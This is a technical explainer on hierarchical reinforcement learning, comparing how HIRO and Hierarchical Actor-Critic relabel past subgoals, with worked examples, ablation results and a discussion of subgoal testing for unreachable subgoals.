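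Neither policy appears in the other's training objective, so improving the low-level policy can't make the high level's data out of date. Training the high-level policy doesn't require a record of the torques the robot used. When Park and colleagues removed the actions from three-quarters of the recordings, the success rate in a large ant maze stayed at about 88%, although it fell from 53% to 38% in a larger one.

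Offline training avoids stale records, but its main drawback is that the agent can't discover its mistakes by trying things out. HIQL's value function can also be too optimistic when chance affects the outcome. If one recorded robot slid to cell 6 by luck, the method treats cell 6 as somewhere the robot can choose to go. The high-level policy learns how far the recorded robots got in k steps, which may be farther than the trained low-level policy can get, so the two policies may not work well together.

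### The current low level or a perfect one

HIRO and HAC keep old experience and train both levels as new experience comes in, so each method must specify which low-level policy the high level's values refer to. HIRO estimates a subgoal's value under the current low-level policy, while HAC estimates the value it would have if the low-level policy were perfect.

Last week, when the robot aimed for cell 6 and ended up in cell 3, the high-level policy should have valued that subgoal as a trip to cell 3 under HIRO, but as a trip to cell 6 under HAC.

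HIRO trains its high-level policy on what the current low-level policy can do, so the training data has to change whenever the low level improves. Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's high level may not learn anything useful until the low level stabilizes. HAC trains its high level as if the low-level policy were already perfect, so low-level updates and exploration noise don't change what the high level is trained on. The high level can therefore learn a route while the robot is still learning to walk, but until the low level catches up, it plans as if the robot were more capable than it is.

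## How HIRO relabels past subgoals

HIRO reuses old high-level experience by changing the subgoal in each record and leaving the states, torques and task rewards unchanged. It looks for a subgoal that would make the current low-level policy output the recorded torques.

If such a subgoal exists, the whole record becomes valid again. The same torques from the same starting state take the robot through the same positions, so it earns the same task rewards and ends up in the same place. HIRO matches the torques rather than just the destination because the task rewards can depend on the route.

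### The search for a new subgoal

Each high-level record covers one subgoal period, which is ten steps in the ant tasks. It contains the state, subgoal, torques and task reward at every step, plus the state at the end. To train on a record, HIRO does the following:

1. It picks ten candidate subgoals for the start of the period.
2. It uses the update rule h to work out what each candidate would have become at every later step, given the states the robot passed through.
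3. It feeds each recorded state and updated candidate to the current low-level policy, and compares the policy's output with the recorded torques.
4. It keeps the candidate with the closest match.
5. It trains the high-level critic on the starting state, the new subgoal, the sum of the task rewards and the final state.

The comparison in step 3 is a likelihood. HIRO adds Gaussian noise to the low-level policy's output during training, so any sequence of torques has some probability under any subgoal. With a noise level of 1, as in the ant experiments, the log-probability of the recorded actions under a candidate g̃ is

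log π_low(a | s, g̃) = −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − π_low(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖² + constant

HIRO sums the squared errors over the steps of the period, so the candidate subgoal with the smallest total is the one under which the current policy would most likely have taken the recorded actions.

The ten candidates are the original subgoal, the displacement the robot achieved, and eight random samples from a Gaussian centered on that displacement. The original is a good choice if the low-level policy has barely changed, as is the displacement if the policy usually reaches its subgoals. Nachum and colleagues set the spread of the samples to a quarter of the high-level policy's range, so the spread is 5 units along each horizontal axis, and they clip the samples to that range. The best subgoal for a record changes as the low-level policy learns, so HIRO has to keep repeating the search.

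### A worked example

Suppose a robot moves along a line and each subgoal lasts two steps. Under the old low-level policy, the robot covers a quarter of the remaining distance to the subgoal at each step. Under the new one, it covers half. In a record from the old policy, the robot starts at 0 with a subgoal of 8. It moves 2, which leaves 6 to go, and then moves 1.5, so it ends at 3.5.

With the original subgoal, the new policy would first move 4 instead of 2, for a squared error of 4. At the recorded position of 2, it would move 3 instead of 1.5, adding 2.25 for a total of 6.25. The table compares this total with those of two other candidate subgoals.

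| Candidate subgoal | New policy's moves at the recorded positions | Total squared error | Where the new policy would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the original) | 4, then 3 | 6.25 | 6 |
| 3.5 (the displacement achieved) | 1.75, then 0.75 | 0.625 | 2.625 |
| 4.5 | 2.25, then 1.25 | 0.125 | 3.375 |

A subgoal of 4.5 gives the lowest possible error, although the high-level policy set a different subgoal and the robot reached a different place. With a noise level of 1, the new policy is about 21 times as likely to make the recorded moves when given a subgoal of 4.5 as when given a subgoal of 8.

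After relabeling, the record pairs a subgoal of 4.5 with an arrival at 3.5, close to the 3.375 that the new policy would reach. Keeping the original subgoal would pair 8 with 3.5, although the new policy would reach 6. Using the displacement as the subgoal would pair 3.5 with 3.5, which assumes that the robot always gets exactly where it is sent, but the new policy would stop at 2.625.

HIRO would find a subgoal close to 4.5 only if one of its random samples landed there. With a spread of 5, there is about a three-in-four chance that at least one of the eight samples falls between 3.5 and 5.5, which would make it a better candidate than the displacement. The search is much cruder for the ant, because its subgoals have about fifteen coordinates and a random sample changes all of them at once.

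Relabeling would also correct the estimated value of cell 6 in the corridor example, which 90 outdated attempts at that cell pulled down to 3.3. HIRO would relabel those attempts with subgoals that take the current policy to about cell 3. The critic would then estimate the value of cell 6 from only the ten recent attempts, which gives 6.

In effect, HIRO's high-level critic scores a subgoal by the actions it produces rather than by the location it specifies. If 3.5 is a good place for the robot to stop, but the robot tends to stop short of its subgoals, the high-level policy learns to output something like 4.5. This helps performance but makes subgoals harder for a person to interpret, because someone who saw the subgoal "4.5" would expect the robot to go farther than it does. Relabeling doesn't change the low-level policy's reward, which still depends on the distance to the subgoal it received.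 The gap between the subgoal and where the robot stops therefore shrinks if the low-level policy gets better at reaching subgoals, but relabeling itself doesn't remove it.

### Where the correction falls short

Sometimes no subgoal would lead the current low-level policy to repeat the recorded actions. A ten-step record of the ant contains 80 torques, and HIRO tries to reproduce them by adjusting only the subgoal, which has about fifteen numbers. If an early version of the low-level policy left the ant thrashing on its back, a policy that has since learned to walk may not produce those torques under any subgoal. HIRO still keeps the best of its ten candidates, however poor the match. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of relabeling therefore leaves some bias.

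The search also tests each candidate on the recorded states, which the current policy might never visit. In the worked example, a subgoal of 4.5 would take the new policy to 2.25 after one step, but HIRO calculates the policy's second move from the recorded state, 2. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* that such gaps build up over a subgoal period. They trained a model of the environment to predict where the current policy would go, and scored candidates on a blend of predicted and recorded states.

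This made little difference. On an ant maze, their version did slightly better than HIRO's, but only when they also moved each old subgoal part of the way toward its new value instead of replacing it outright. Without this partial update, it learned more slowly than HIRO's version at first. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in the predicted states may have compounded. Another possible reason is that, with their settings, the formula still gives the recorded state about two-thirds of the weight at the tenth step.

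They also found that relabeling can produce subgoals unlike any the high-level policy had set, and they blame these for some instability in training. They tried to prevent this by moving the old subgoals only part of the way, but the results were sensitive to how far they moved them.

Exploration noise can change a label even when the low-level policy hasn't changed, so a changed label is weak evidence of a changed policy. Suppose the policy still covers a quarter of the remaining distance, but noise increases its first move from 2 to 2.5. Its second move is then 1.375, a quarter of the remaining 5.5. A subgoal of 9 fits these moves better than the true subgoal of 8, with a squared error of 0.125 instead of 0.25. The new label may be no worse than the original, since without noise a subgoal of 9 would take the robot very close to where it ended up.

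Liu and Jing's more basic objection is that once HIRO replaces a subgoal, the critic learns nothing directly about the original. In the worked example, the critic learns about a subgoal of 4.5, but the high-level policy might need an estimate of 8's value for the improved robot. Unless the buffer holds recent attempts at 8, that estimate depends on how well the network generalizes from other subgoals.

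Liu and Jing measured how often relabeling changed the subgoal in 16 trained agents. On average, 27.9% of the relabeled inputs kept their original subgoal, so most of the training targets in this part of their method were for subgoals that the high-level policy hadn't chosen. Some of the changes may be due to noise. The agents used Liu and Jing's own method, HTB, which relabels shorter stretches of experience as well as full subgoal periods, so the figure for HIRO could differ.

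### Alternatives that Nachum and colleagues tried

The appendix to the HIRO paper describes several corrections besides importance weighting. Nachum and colleagues tested them only in preliminary experiments, and none worked as well as the one they adopted.

A method similar to HIRO's looks for a subgoal that makes the importance weight w equal to 1, by minimizing (1 − w)² or (log w)². The two methods often choose the same subgoal, but they handle noise differently. In the example where noise increased the first move to 2.5, the policy hadn't changed, so a subgoal of 8 has a weight of exactly 1 and the weight-based method would keep it. HIRO would choose 9, which has a weight of about 1.06.

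Alternatively, the algorithm could keep the old subgoal and replace the final state with a prediction of where the current policy would end up, but learning to make that prediction can be as hard as building a full model of the environment. Nachum and colleagues tried a shortcut that assumes the low-level policy ends up close to its subgoal. The same assumption can also be applied in reverse, by replacing the subgoal with the achieved displacement plus some noise. In the worked example, these shortcuts would pair a subgoal of 8 with an arrival near 8, or a subgoal near 3.5 with an arrival at 3.5. Both pairings are wrong for a policy that covers only three-quarters of the distance in two steps.

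The appendix gives no scores, but the main experiments include a version of HIRO that uses the achieved displacement with a small amount of noise. Nachum and colleagues built it to imitate part of FeUdal Networks, an earlier method with learned goals. It succeeded 56% of the time on Push, 1% on Fall and never on Maze, and its average reward on Gather was 0.41, compared with HIRO's 3.02. The Push result varied widely between runs, so some runs may have learned the task while others failed. The assumption that the ant moves as its subgoal directs seems poor while the ant is still learning to walk.

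### The 2018 results

HIRO's success rates were 99% on Maze, 92% on Push and 66% on Fall. None of the published methods that Nachum and colleagues ran for comparison exceeded 2% on any of the three tasks. One of them, SNN4HRL, learns a set of movement skills, then freezes them while a high-level policy learns to choose among them. It scored 2% on Push and 0% on the other two tasks, even after about 40 million steps of training.

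That gap doesn't measure the value of relabeling, because the methods differ in many other ways. A better test is to train HIRO on its old records without relabeling the subgoals. Nachum and colleagues found that this "can do quite well", and that relabeling helped mainly on the harder tasks, Push and Fall, where the benefit was significant. They present this comparison as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

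It makes sense that performance drops more on the harder tasks. In both, the ant has to move a block to the right place before it can reach the target, so the high-level policy needs a fairly precise estimate of where a subgoal will take the ant. A rough estimate may be enough to follow a corridor. But the ablation can't confirm this explanation, because the tasks also differ in how long the ant takes to learn them.

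The correction was still imperfect in 2018. On Gather, HIRO did worse than a version whose low-level policy was pretrained and then frozen, so that it needed no correction. Nachum and colleagues took this as a sign that a better correction could bring a significant improvement.

Kreidieh and colleagues later saw a similar gain from relabeling in their own implementation of HIRO. In an ant maze where the agent earned reward only at the target, Wang and colleagues found that relabeling led to faster learning than using old records unchanged. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) uses relabeling to train a two-level controller for wheeled and other mobile robots. Like HIRO, it chooses the subgoal that best reproduces the recorded actions.

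### Why HIRO scored lower in 2026

In October 2026, Liu and Jing reported much lower scores for HIRO on the two tasks where relabeling had mattered most.

| | HIRO in 2018 | HIRO in the 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Success on Push | 92% | 0% |
| Success on Fall | 66% | 9.6% |
| Policy scored | Best within 10 million steps | The one at exactly 10 million steps |
| Number of runs | 10 | 5 |
| Code | The developers' own | A new PyTorch implementation |
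| Low-level discount factor | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Scoring the best policy in a run gives higher numbers than scoring the policy at a single point in training. Nachum and colleagues evaluated HIRO on 50 episodes every 50,000 steps, or 200 times per run. An agent with a true success rate of 50% throughout training would score about 69% in its best evaluation by chance alone. Real agents also get better and worse as they train, so a score from a single point can be far below the best one. Watanabe and colleagues, who used the same tasks, found that their own method's success rate rose steadily on Maze but fluctuated on Push and Fall.

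Scoring the final policy can't easily explain the result on Push, though. It would turn 92% into 0% only if all five runs had learned the task and then forgotten it by the last evaluation. More likely, Liu and Jing's version of HIRO never learned Push well.

The ant's average return on Push was about −5,554 over 500 steps, so it was on average 11.1 units from a target that starts 19 units away. The ant may have headed straight for the target, pushed the block into the gap and got stuck behind it. But Liu and Jing don't describe its behavior, and other paths could give the same average.

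The differences in code may matter more. Liu and Jing write that their comparison doesn't exactly reproduce the original HIRO software. Their lower discount factor alone changes what the low-level policy learns, since it puts 40% of the weight on the first ten steps instead of 9.6%. They also train in batches after each episode, whereas the original updates its low-level policy after every step. Kreidieh and colleagues, whose HIRO scores also differed from the published ones, list software versions, training settings and implementation details as possible causes.

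Scores on these tasks also depend on what counts as success. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the ant to finish within 1.5 units of the target, whereas Nachum and colleagues allowed 5. Liu and Jing don't separate the effects of the scoring, the code and the number of runs. Doing so would require running the original code under the new conditions.

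HTB's lead over HIRO is less certain on Push than on Fall. HTB averaged 14.0% on Push, and with only five runs, the uncertainty range for its lead includes zero.

### Turning relabeling off in HTB

Liu and Jing also trained HTB without relabeling. HTB normally relabels the subgoals for its multi-step targets, which sum the recorded rewards to the end of the subgoal period. Its single-step targets keep the original subgoal. The table includes a version with only multi-step targets, which is closer to HIRO. Some of its scores are derived from the differences that Liu and Jing report. In the Reacher task, a robot arm earns reward only when it reaches a target.

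| Task | Training targets | Success with relabeling | Success without relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Both kinds (HTB) | 32.8% | 24.4% |
| Fall | Multi-step only | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| Push | Both kinds (HTB) | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Push | Multi-step only | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Reacher | Both kinds (HTB) | 32.4% | 96.1% |
| Reacher | Multi-step only | 92.8% | 95.4% |

On Fall and Push, relabeling helped both versions, in line with the 2018 ablation. But when Liu and Jing slightly changed the balance between the two kinds of target, HTB did 5 or 6 points better on Push without relabeling. On Fall, it still did more than 20 points better with relabeling after the same changes.

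On Reacher, turning off relabeling raised HTB's success rate from 32.4% to 96.1%, but relabeling lowered the multi-step version's success rate by less than 3 points. On this task, the large drop appears only when HTB combines relabeled targets with single-step targets for the original subgoals. Liu and Jing found that relabeling made the network updates from the two kinds of target less compatible. The cosine similarity between the updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.31 with relabeling and 0.84 without it.

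Of 64 Reacher configurations that combined single-step and multi-step targets, 60 did better without relabeling, and the average gain across all 64 was about 27 points. HIRO has no single-step targets at the high level, so the multi-step results are the better guide to it. They suggest that relabeling helps when the ant has to move a block, but does anywhere from little to serious harm when an arm only has to reach a target. In another version of the Reacher task that also rewards the arm only when it succeeds, training with multi-step targets led to success 54.3% of the time without relabeling and 12.7% with it.

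## How HAC trains each level as if the one below were perfect

When the low-level policy misses a subgoal, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) records the state the robot reached as if it had been the subgoal. This new label doesn't depend on the low-level policy's later progress, so HAC relabels each record only once, before storing it, whereas HIRO has to keep repeating its search for a label. However, HAC's relabeling means that its high-level policy can learn only from certain kinds of reward.

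### Levels, subgoals and attempts

The designer chooses the number of levels, k, and every level observes the full state. In Levy and colleagues' three-level ant, the top policy picks a state on the way to the target, the middle policy picks one closer to the ant's current state, and the lowest policy moves the legs.

Each level has at most H attempts to reach its goal. An attempt is one set of torques at the bottom level and one subgoal at any higher level. With H = 10, a subgoal from the middle level lasts for up to 10 bottom-level attempts, and one from the top level lasts for up to 100.

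Adding levels shortens the sequence of decisions that each policy has to learn. Suppose a task takes 500 movements. With two levels and H = 25, the top policy chooses about 20 subgoals, and the lower policy has up to 25 movements to reach each one. With three levels and H = 10, the policies need sequences of about 5, 10 and 10 decisions. Shorter sequences are easier to learn because bootstrapping spreads a reward backward one decision at a time. But much of this advantage disappears if each level can start learning only after the one below it has finished.

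### Turning a miss into a hit

Levy and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that has a two-level policy and must reach a yellow flag. The low-level policy gets H = 5 actions to reach each subgoal. From the starting state s₀, the high-level policy picks the subgoal g₀, but the low-level policy misses it and ends in s₁ after five actions. HAC then creates a hindsight action transition, in which s₁ replaces g₀ as the high-level policy's action. The reward is −1 because the robot hasn't reached the flag. If the robot also misses its next subgoal and ends in s₂, HAC records s₂ as the subgoal chosen in s₁.

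The high-level policy learns from these records which subgoals lie within five movements of each other. But if the robot never reaches the flag, every reward in the records is −1. HAC therefore applies hindsight replay to them too, adding copies called hindsight goal transitions, in which the goal is a state the robot reached during the same sequence of attempts. The table shows the high level's records if the robot ends in s₅ after five subgoals.

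| High-level record | State | Subgoal | Next state | Goal | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relabeling | s₀ | g₀ | s₁ | Flag | −1 | γ |
| Hindsight action transition | s₀ | s₁ | s₁ | Flag | −1 | γ |
| First hindsight goal transition | s₀ | s₁ | s₁ | s₅ | −1 | γ |
| Last hindsight goal transition | s₄ | s₅ | s₅ | s₅ | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains a success. The critic can learn through bootstrapping that a robot in s₀ with the goal s₅ has a return of about −3.94 at γ = 0.99, because the robot receives a penalty for each of the first four subgoals. The network may then generalize from s₅ to other goals, including the flag.

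HAC keeps the low level's ordinary records, which have g₀ as the goal, and adds copies that replace g₀ with a state such as s₁. In the copies, the fifth movement has a reward of 0 and the first four have a reward of −1. If each of the five subgoals takes five movements, the episode produces 50 low-level records and 10 high-level ones.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018) trace the learning process in a row of five squares. The agent starts in square 1, its goal is square 5, and each subgoal lasts for at most two moves. For simplicity, they assume that the agent always moves right and that the high-level policy proposes square 5 until it finds something better.

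In the first episode, the agent misses its first subgoal and stops in square 3. It then reaches square 5, so the high level learns that square 5 is a good subgoal from square 3. In the second episode, the agent stops in square 3 again. The high level already has a useful value for square 3, so it now learns from the relabeled record that square 3 is a good subgoal from square 1. After three moves of the second episode, both levels have learned everything they need. An agent without a hierarchy learns the right move in one more square per episode, so it needs four episodes.

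### Why old records stay valid

In HAC's relabeled records, the subgoal and the next state are the same. When the robot in the corridor aims for cell 6 but stops in cell 3, HAC records a successful trip to cell 3. Once the robot can reach cell 6, HAC records a trip to cell 6. The first record remains valid however well the robot learns to walk.

Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, prove this formally. They write the distribution of relabeled records at time t in training as

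p_t(s, â, r̂, s′) = p_t(s, â) × p(s′, r̂ | s, â)

Here â is the relabeled subgoal and r̂ is the reward recalculated for it. Only the first factor depends on t, since it describes which subgoals appear in the data. The second stays fixed because the next state is â and the reward depends only on s and â. A robot that has just begun to walk produces records of short trips. HAC can keep those records valid, but it can't produce records of longer trips the robot has never made.

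*HAC Explore* (2021) explains that this training encourages the high-level policy to find the shortest path of subgoals even if the current low-level policy can't follow it. HAC partly counters this with subgoal testing, which penalizes the high level for some of the subgoals that the low level misses.

Chance can make HAC's high-level policy too optimistic, as it can with HIQL's, because HAC treats a state the robot reached through a random push as one it can reach on purpose.

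The proof also requires each subgoal to specify the full state. Gürtler and colleagues explain that if a subgoal specifies only the robot's own position and something else is moving, the next state depends on how long the robot takes to reach the subgoal. Suppose a platform moves one cell per step. Early in training, the robot takes eight steps to reach its subgoal, so the platform moves eight cells. Later the robot takes four steps, so the platform moves only four cells. HAC records the same subgoal both times, but the platform ends up in different places. The reward for taking the shortest route encourages the low-level policy to get faster, so the outcome keeps changing until that policy stops improving.

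The designer could include the platform's position in the subgoal, but the high-level policy would then have to predict the platform's movement to set a subgoal the robot could reach. In Gürtler and colleagues' method, the high-level policy chooses both where the robot should go and when it should arrive. This method solved three new tasks with moving objects where earlier methods failed to learn a stable solution.

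### When the route matters

A relabeled record must also contain the reward that a perfect low-level policy would have received. HAC has no model of the environment, so it can't work out which route that policy would have taken. Levy and colleagues therefore require the high level's reward to depend only on the state reached and the goal. Their reward of −1 or 0 meets this condition.

Liu and Jing give an example in which the high level's data remain non-stationary after relabeling. Two low-level policies reach the same place, but one collects a total reward of 1 on the way and the other collects 10. After relabeling, their records have the same state, subgoal and next state but different rewards. If the buffer holds 90 records from the first policy and 10 from the second, the average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. That average rises toward 10 as records from the second policy replace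 those from the first.

The right value may not be 10 either, because a perfect low-level policy in HAC takes the shortest route, which might be the one that earns 1.

With HAC's own reward, both routes earn 0 if they end at the goal and −1 otherwise. This makes the records consistent, but it gives the high-level policy no reason to prefer the route that would have collected 10. The return also reflects a route's length only roughly. With H = 5, routes of six and ten movements both need two subgoals, so they give the high-level policy the same return if the level below executes perfectly.

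The condition rules out the original rewards of several HIRO tasks, including Gather and Maze, where the total reward depends on the ant's route.

The condition also rules out a task reward that penalizes harm along the way. Suppose a robot can reach a door by walking around a flower bed or straight through it, and the designer wants to subtract 10 for trampling the flowers. HIRO's high-level policy can learn from this penalty because HIRO keeps the recorded rewards together with the torques that produced them, but HAC's can learn from it only by losing the guarantee that old records stay valid.

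A designer can partly work around this. If the damage remains visible in the state, the task's goal could require the robot to be at the door with the flowers intact. HAC allows this goal because it depends only on the final state. This goal wouldn't cover harm that leaves no trace in the state, such as frightening a bystander. The designer could add a running count of harmful events to the state, but the high-level policy would then have to choose a value for that count in every subgoal.

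Another option is to penalize harm at the lowest level. Levy and colleagues say their framework is flexible about the reward there. Relabeling doesn't hide the route at that level, because each record covers only one movement. But the low-level policy would no longer have a pure goal-reaching reward. The high-level policy would also have little reason to avoid subgoals beyond the flower bed, unless the low-level policy avoided the flowers so consistently that it began to miss those subgoals.

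### Results with one, two and three levels

Levy and colleagues tested HAC on an inverted pendulum, a simulated UR5 robot arm and two ant tasks, and a discrete-state version on grid worlds. They ran each agent 50 times on the grid worlds and at least seven times on the continuous tasks. Each added level improved the results on every task.

The single-level agents also used hindsight replay, so hindsight replay alone doesn't explain the hierarchical agents' advantage. Levy and colleagues trained the single-level agents with and without target networks, slowly changing copies of the networks that can stabilize bootstrapping, and reported the better result.

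On a very simple task in the 2018 paper, set in a row of nine squares, an agent with three levels took three episodes to reach a success rate of nearly 100%, while ordinary Q-learning took eight.

It is harder to say which part of HAC produces the gain. The two-level robots used a larger H than the three-level ones, so subgoal length changed along with the number of levels. These effects are hard to separate because a third level is useful partly because it allows shorter subgoals. The ablations in the HAC paper cover only subgoal testing, so they don't measure how much hindsight action transitions contribute compared with hindsight goal transitions.

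In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) trained HAC ten times on each of four tasks. They also let the trained policies choose a new subgoal at every step instead of keeping each subgoal until the robot reached it or ran out of attempts.

| Task | Success with ordinary HAC | Success with new subgoals at every step |
|---|---|---|
| UR5 arm | 73.1% | 76.3% |
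| Ant reaching a target | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| Ant in four rooms | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| Ant reaching a target, with random transitions | 49.1% | 72.1% |

HAC learned all three original tasks fairly well, but its success rate on the ant task was 43 percentage points lower when the environment sometimes moved the ant at random. Choosing new subgoals at every step roughly halved that gap without further training, so much of the loss came from keeping a subgoal after a random event had made it a poor choice. The remaining gap could be because the task was harder or because HAC overvalued states the ant had reached by luck.

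### HAC against HIRO

Three papers compare HAC, or its relabeling rule, with HIRO, and they don't agree.

| Comparison | Task | Task reward | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Pendulum, UR5 arm, ant reaching a target | Changes only when the agent reaches the goal | Two-level HAC and HIRO | HAC well ahead on all three |
| Kreidieh and colleagues | Two-legged robot playing soccer | Depends on the ball's position at every step | Modified HAC and HIRO | HAC failed, HIRO learned slowly |
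| Wang and colleagues | U-shaped ant maze | Only at the target | The two relabeling rules | HIRO's rule ahead |

Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why HAC outperforms HIRO. HIRO doesn't use hindsight replay at either level, and its high-level policy may not learn much until the low-level policy stabilizes. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. When reward comes only at the goal, hindsight goal transitions could account for much of HAC's lead, even if HAC handled the changing low-level policy no better than HIRO.

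The choice of tasks may also have favored HAC. In later experiments with HTB, Liu and Jing found that HIRO-style relabeling could seriously harm performance when a robot arm only had to reach a target, as in one of the three tasks compared here. The comparison also left out the four-room task, the HAC ant task most similar to HIRO's mazes.

The soccer result is easier to explain. The robot has to walk to a ball and dribble it to a target, and it earns reward at every step according to the ball's distance from the target, so the total reward over a subgoal period depends on the route. The subgoals specify the robot's body and feet but not the ball. Two attempts can therefore end with the robot in the same pose and the ball in different places, so HAC's relabeled records can pair the same subgoal with different rewards and next states.

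Kreidieh and colleagues also ran HAC on Gather, which has similar problems because the subgoals don't specify which apples remain. HAC did worse than their own method, which trains the high-level policy partly on the low-level policy's reward. Adding this feature to HAC improved its results, but it still did worse than their method. Neither task meets the conditions that HAC relies on, so its poor results are weak evidence of how it performs on tasks that do.

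Kreidieh and colleagues also changed HAC to make the comparison between methods fairer. They used TD3, a newer variant of DDPG, and made the subgoals relative to the robot's position. They also replaced the low level's reward, which depended only on whether it reached the subgoal, with one based on its distance to the subgoal, because they thought the original reward gave the low-level policy too little feedback. The new reward may have hurt HAC, since Andrychowicz and colleagues found that hindsight replay stopped working on their robot-arm tasks when they made a similar change.

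In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an ant had to reach a place in a fixed maze and earned reward only when it got there. Over five runs, HAC's relabeling rule did better than no relabeling but worse than HIRO's. The task and its infrequent rewards should suit HAC, so neither can easily explain this result.

Wang and colleagues argue that HAC's labels fit the low-level policy that collected the data, not the current one, and that this makes non-stationarity worse. The second claim seems wrong, because HAC's labels aren't meant to fit the current policy and don't go out of date when it changes. A more likely problem is that HAC's high-level policy keeps making plans that an ant still learning to walk can't carry out.

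The version of HIRO that used the achieved displacement as the label never succeeded on Maze, which supports the same conclusion. Its rule is close to HAC's, but the task reward in that experiment depended on the route, so it wasn't a fair test of HAC.

Wang and colleagues' comparison also tests only part of HAC, its relabeling rule. HIRO's rule may have won partly because the agent with HAC's rule lacked subgoal testing, HAC's main protection against overambitious plans. The complete HAC algorithm probably has an advantage when the agent only has to reach a goal state and reward is rare. The evidence that its relabeling rule is better than HIRO's is much weaker, and in ant mazes the rule may well be worse.

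Recent papers tend to test only one of the two methods. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* (2025) reports a success rate of 72% for HIRO on one version of a U-shaped ant maze and 59% on a W-shaped one, but its results table doesn't include HAC. One of Liu and Jing's two 2026 papers uses HIRO as the main baseline for HTB, and the other, on when to choose new subgoals, uses HAC. Their scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which method is better. A more informative experiment would add hindsight replay to HIRO and compare it with the complete HAC algorithm in the same maze, with reward only at the target.

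## Subgoals the low level cannot reach

Even a perfect low-level policy can move only a limited distance in one subgoal period. In Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), the high-level policy doesn't learn this limit from the relabeled records, so HAC needs a separate safeguard, subgoal testing. Later methods restrict the high-level policy by changing its objective, its choice of subgoals or the data it learns from.

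### What counts as reachable

A subgoal is reachable if the robot's current low-level policy can get it there before the subgoal period ends. Suppose the robot in the corridor has ten steps and can move at most one cell per step, but its current policy wastes some steps and gets no farther than cell 6. Subgoals beyond cell 6 are then unreachable under that policy.

| Subgoal | Perfect low-level policy | Present low-level policy |
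|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Cell 9 | Reaches it | Misses it |
| Cell 14 | Misses it | Misses it |

The high-level policy should learn to avoid cell 14 for good, but cell 9 will become a useful subgoal once the robot walks better.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define reachability without reference to the present policy. Their shortest transition distance is the average number of steps that the best possible policy needs to get from one state to another:

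d(s₁, s₂) = min over all policies π of E[T | π]

Here T is the number of steps until the robot first arrives in s₂. A subgoal is within reach if this distance is at most k, the length of the subgoal period. The measure can differ greatly from straight-line distance, since a point just behind a wall may be one unit away but take 40 steps to reach. It can also depend on direction. A robot can drop off a ledge in one step but may need many to get back up.

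The average number of steps can mislead when chance affects the trip. If a trip takes 2 steps half the time and 16 steps otherwise, the average is 9, yet a robot with 10 steps misses the subgoal half the time. *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, therefore also defines a wider region that includes every subgoal some policy has any chance of reaching in time.

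### Why hindsight doesn't rule out distant subgoals

If the critic scores an action too highly, a reinforcement learning agent usually tries the action, gets a poor result, and learns from the record to lower the score. HAC's hindsight action transitions prevent this correction. When the high-level policy chooses cell 14 but the robot stops in cell 6, HAC records a successful trip to cell 6 and doesn't record the result of choosing cell 14.

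The critic's score for cell 14 then depends entirely on how the network generalizes from subgoals that the robot did reach. The actor learns to output the subgoal with the highest score, so it will tend to choose distant subgoals that the critic overrates.

The critic may plausibly overrate one subgoal in particular, the task's goal. In every hindsight record where the subgoal and the goal are the same state, the robot reached it and the reward was 0, the best possible. The critic could easily learn that choosing the goal as the subgoal is always worth 0. Suppose the robot is at cell 0 and the goal is cell 30. The best real plan goes through cells 10 and 20 and is worth about −2, so with that error the high-level policy would choose cell 30 immediately, although the robot can't get there in ten steps.

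Levy and colleagues consider a second problem less serious. The high-level policy may choose a route the robot can't yet follow over a slightly longer one that it can already follow to the goal.

### How subgoal testing works

HAC deals with both problems by testing some subgoals and penalizing the high-level policy for those that the robot misses:

1. After a level chooses a subgoal, HAC decides at random whether to test it, with a probability of 0.3.
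2. During a test, every level below follows its policy exactly, without exploration noise.
3. If the robot misses the subgoal within H attempts, HAC stores an extra record that keeps the original subgoal, with a reward of −H and a discount factor of 0.
4. HAC also stores the usual hindsight action transition for the state that the robot reached.

In the example with the yellow flag, H is 5. Suppose the robot is in s₂ and the high-level policy chooses a subgoal at the flag, which is more than five movements away. If HAC tests this subgoal, the robot does not reach it and the high level receives a reward of −5.

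The penalty lowers the value of a missed subgoal to −H, the lowest value the critic can output. Setting the discount factor to 0 leaves out the value of the state the robot reached, because that state would change as the low-level policy improved. Turning off the noise keeps the high-level policy from being penalized for a random movement.

The effect depends on how far away the subgoal is and what the robot can do:

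- **No policy could reach it in H actions.** The critic sees only penalties for this subgoal and learns a value of −H.
- **The present policy reaches it.** Testing has little or no effect.
- **A perfect policy would reach it, but the present one doesn't.** The critic learns a weighted average of the hindsight value and the penalty.

Suppose H is 10, so the penalty is −10, and hindsight gives an ambitious subgoal a value of −2. If the critic trains on nine hindsight records for every penalty, it learns a value of 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−10) = −2.8. If it trains on equal numbers of each, it learns −6. If a more cautious subgoal is worth −3, the high-level policy picks the ambitious subgoal in the first case and the cautious one in the second.

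Levy and colleagues expect hindsight records to outweigh the penalties, because HAC creates a hindsight record after every subgoal but a penalty after only some of them. That is true overall, but not necessarily for a particular subgoal. If the robot aims for cell 9 and stops in cell 6, the hindsight record is for cell 6. Cell 9 gets one only when the robot ends up there. Until then, nothing in the records distinguishes cell 9 from cell 14, which the robot can never reach.

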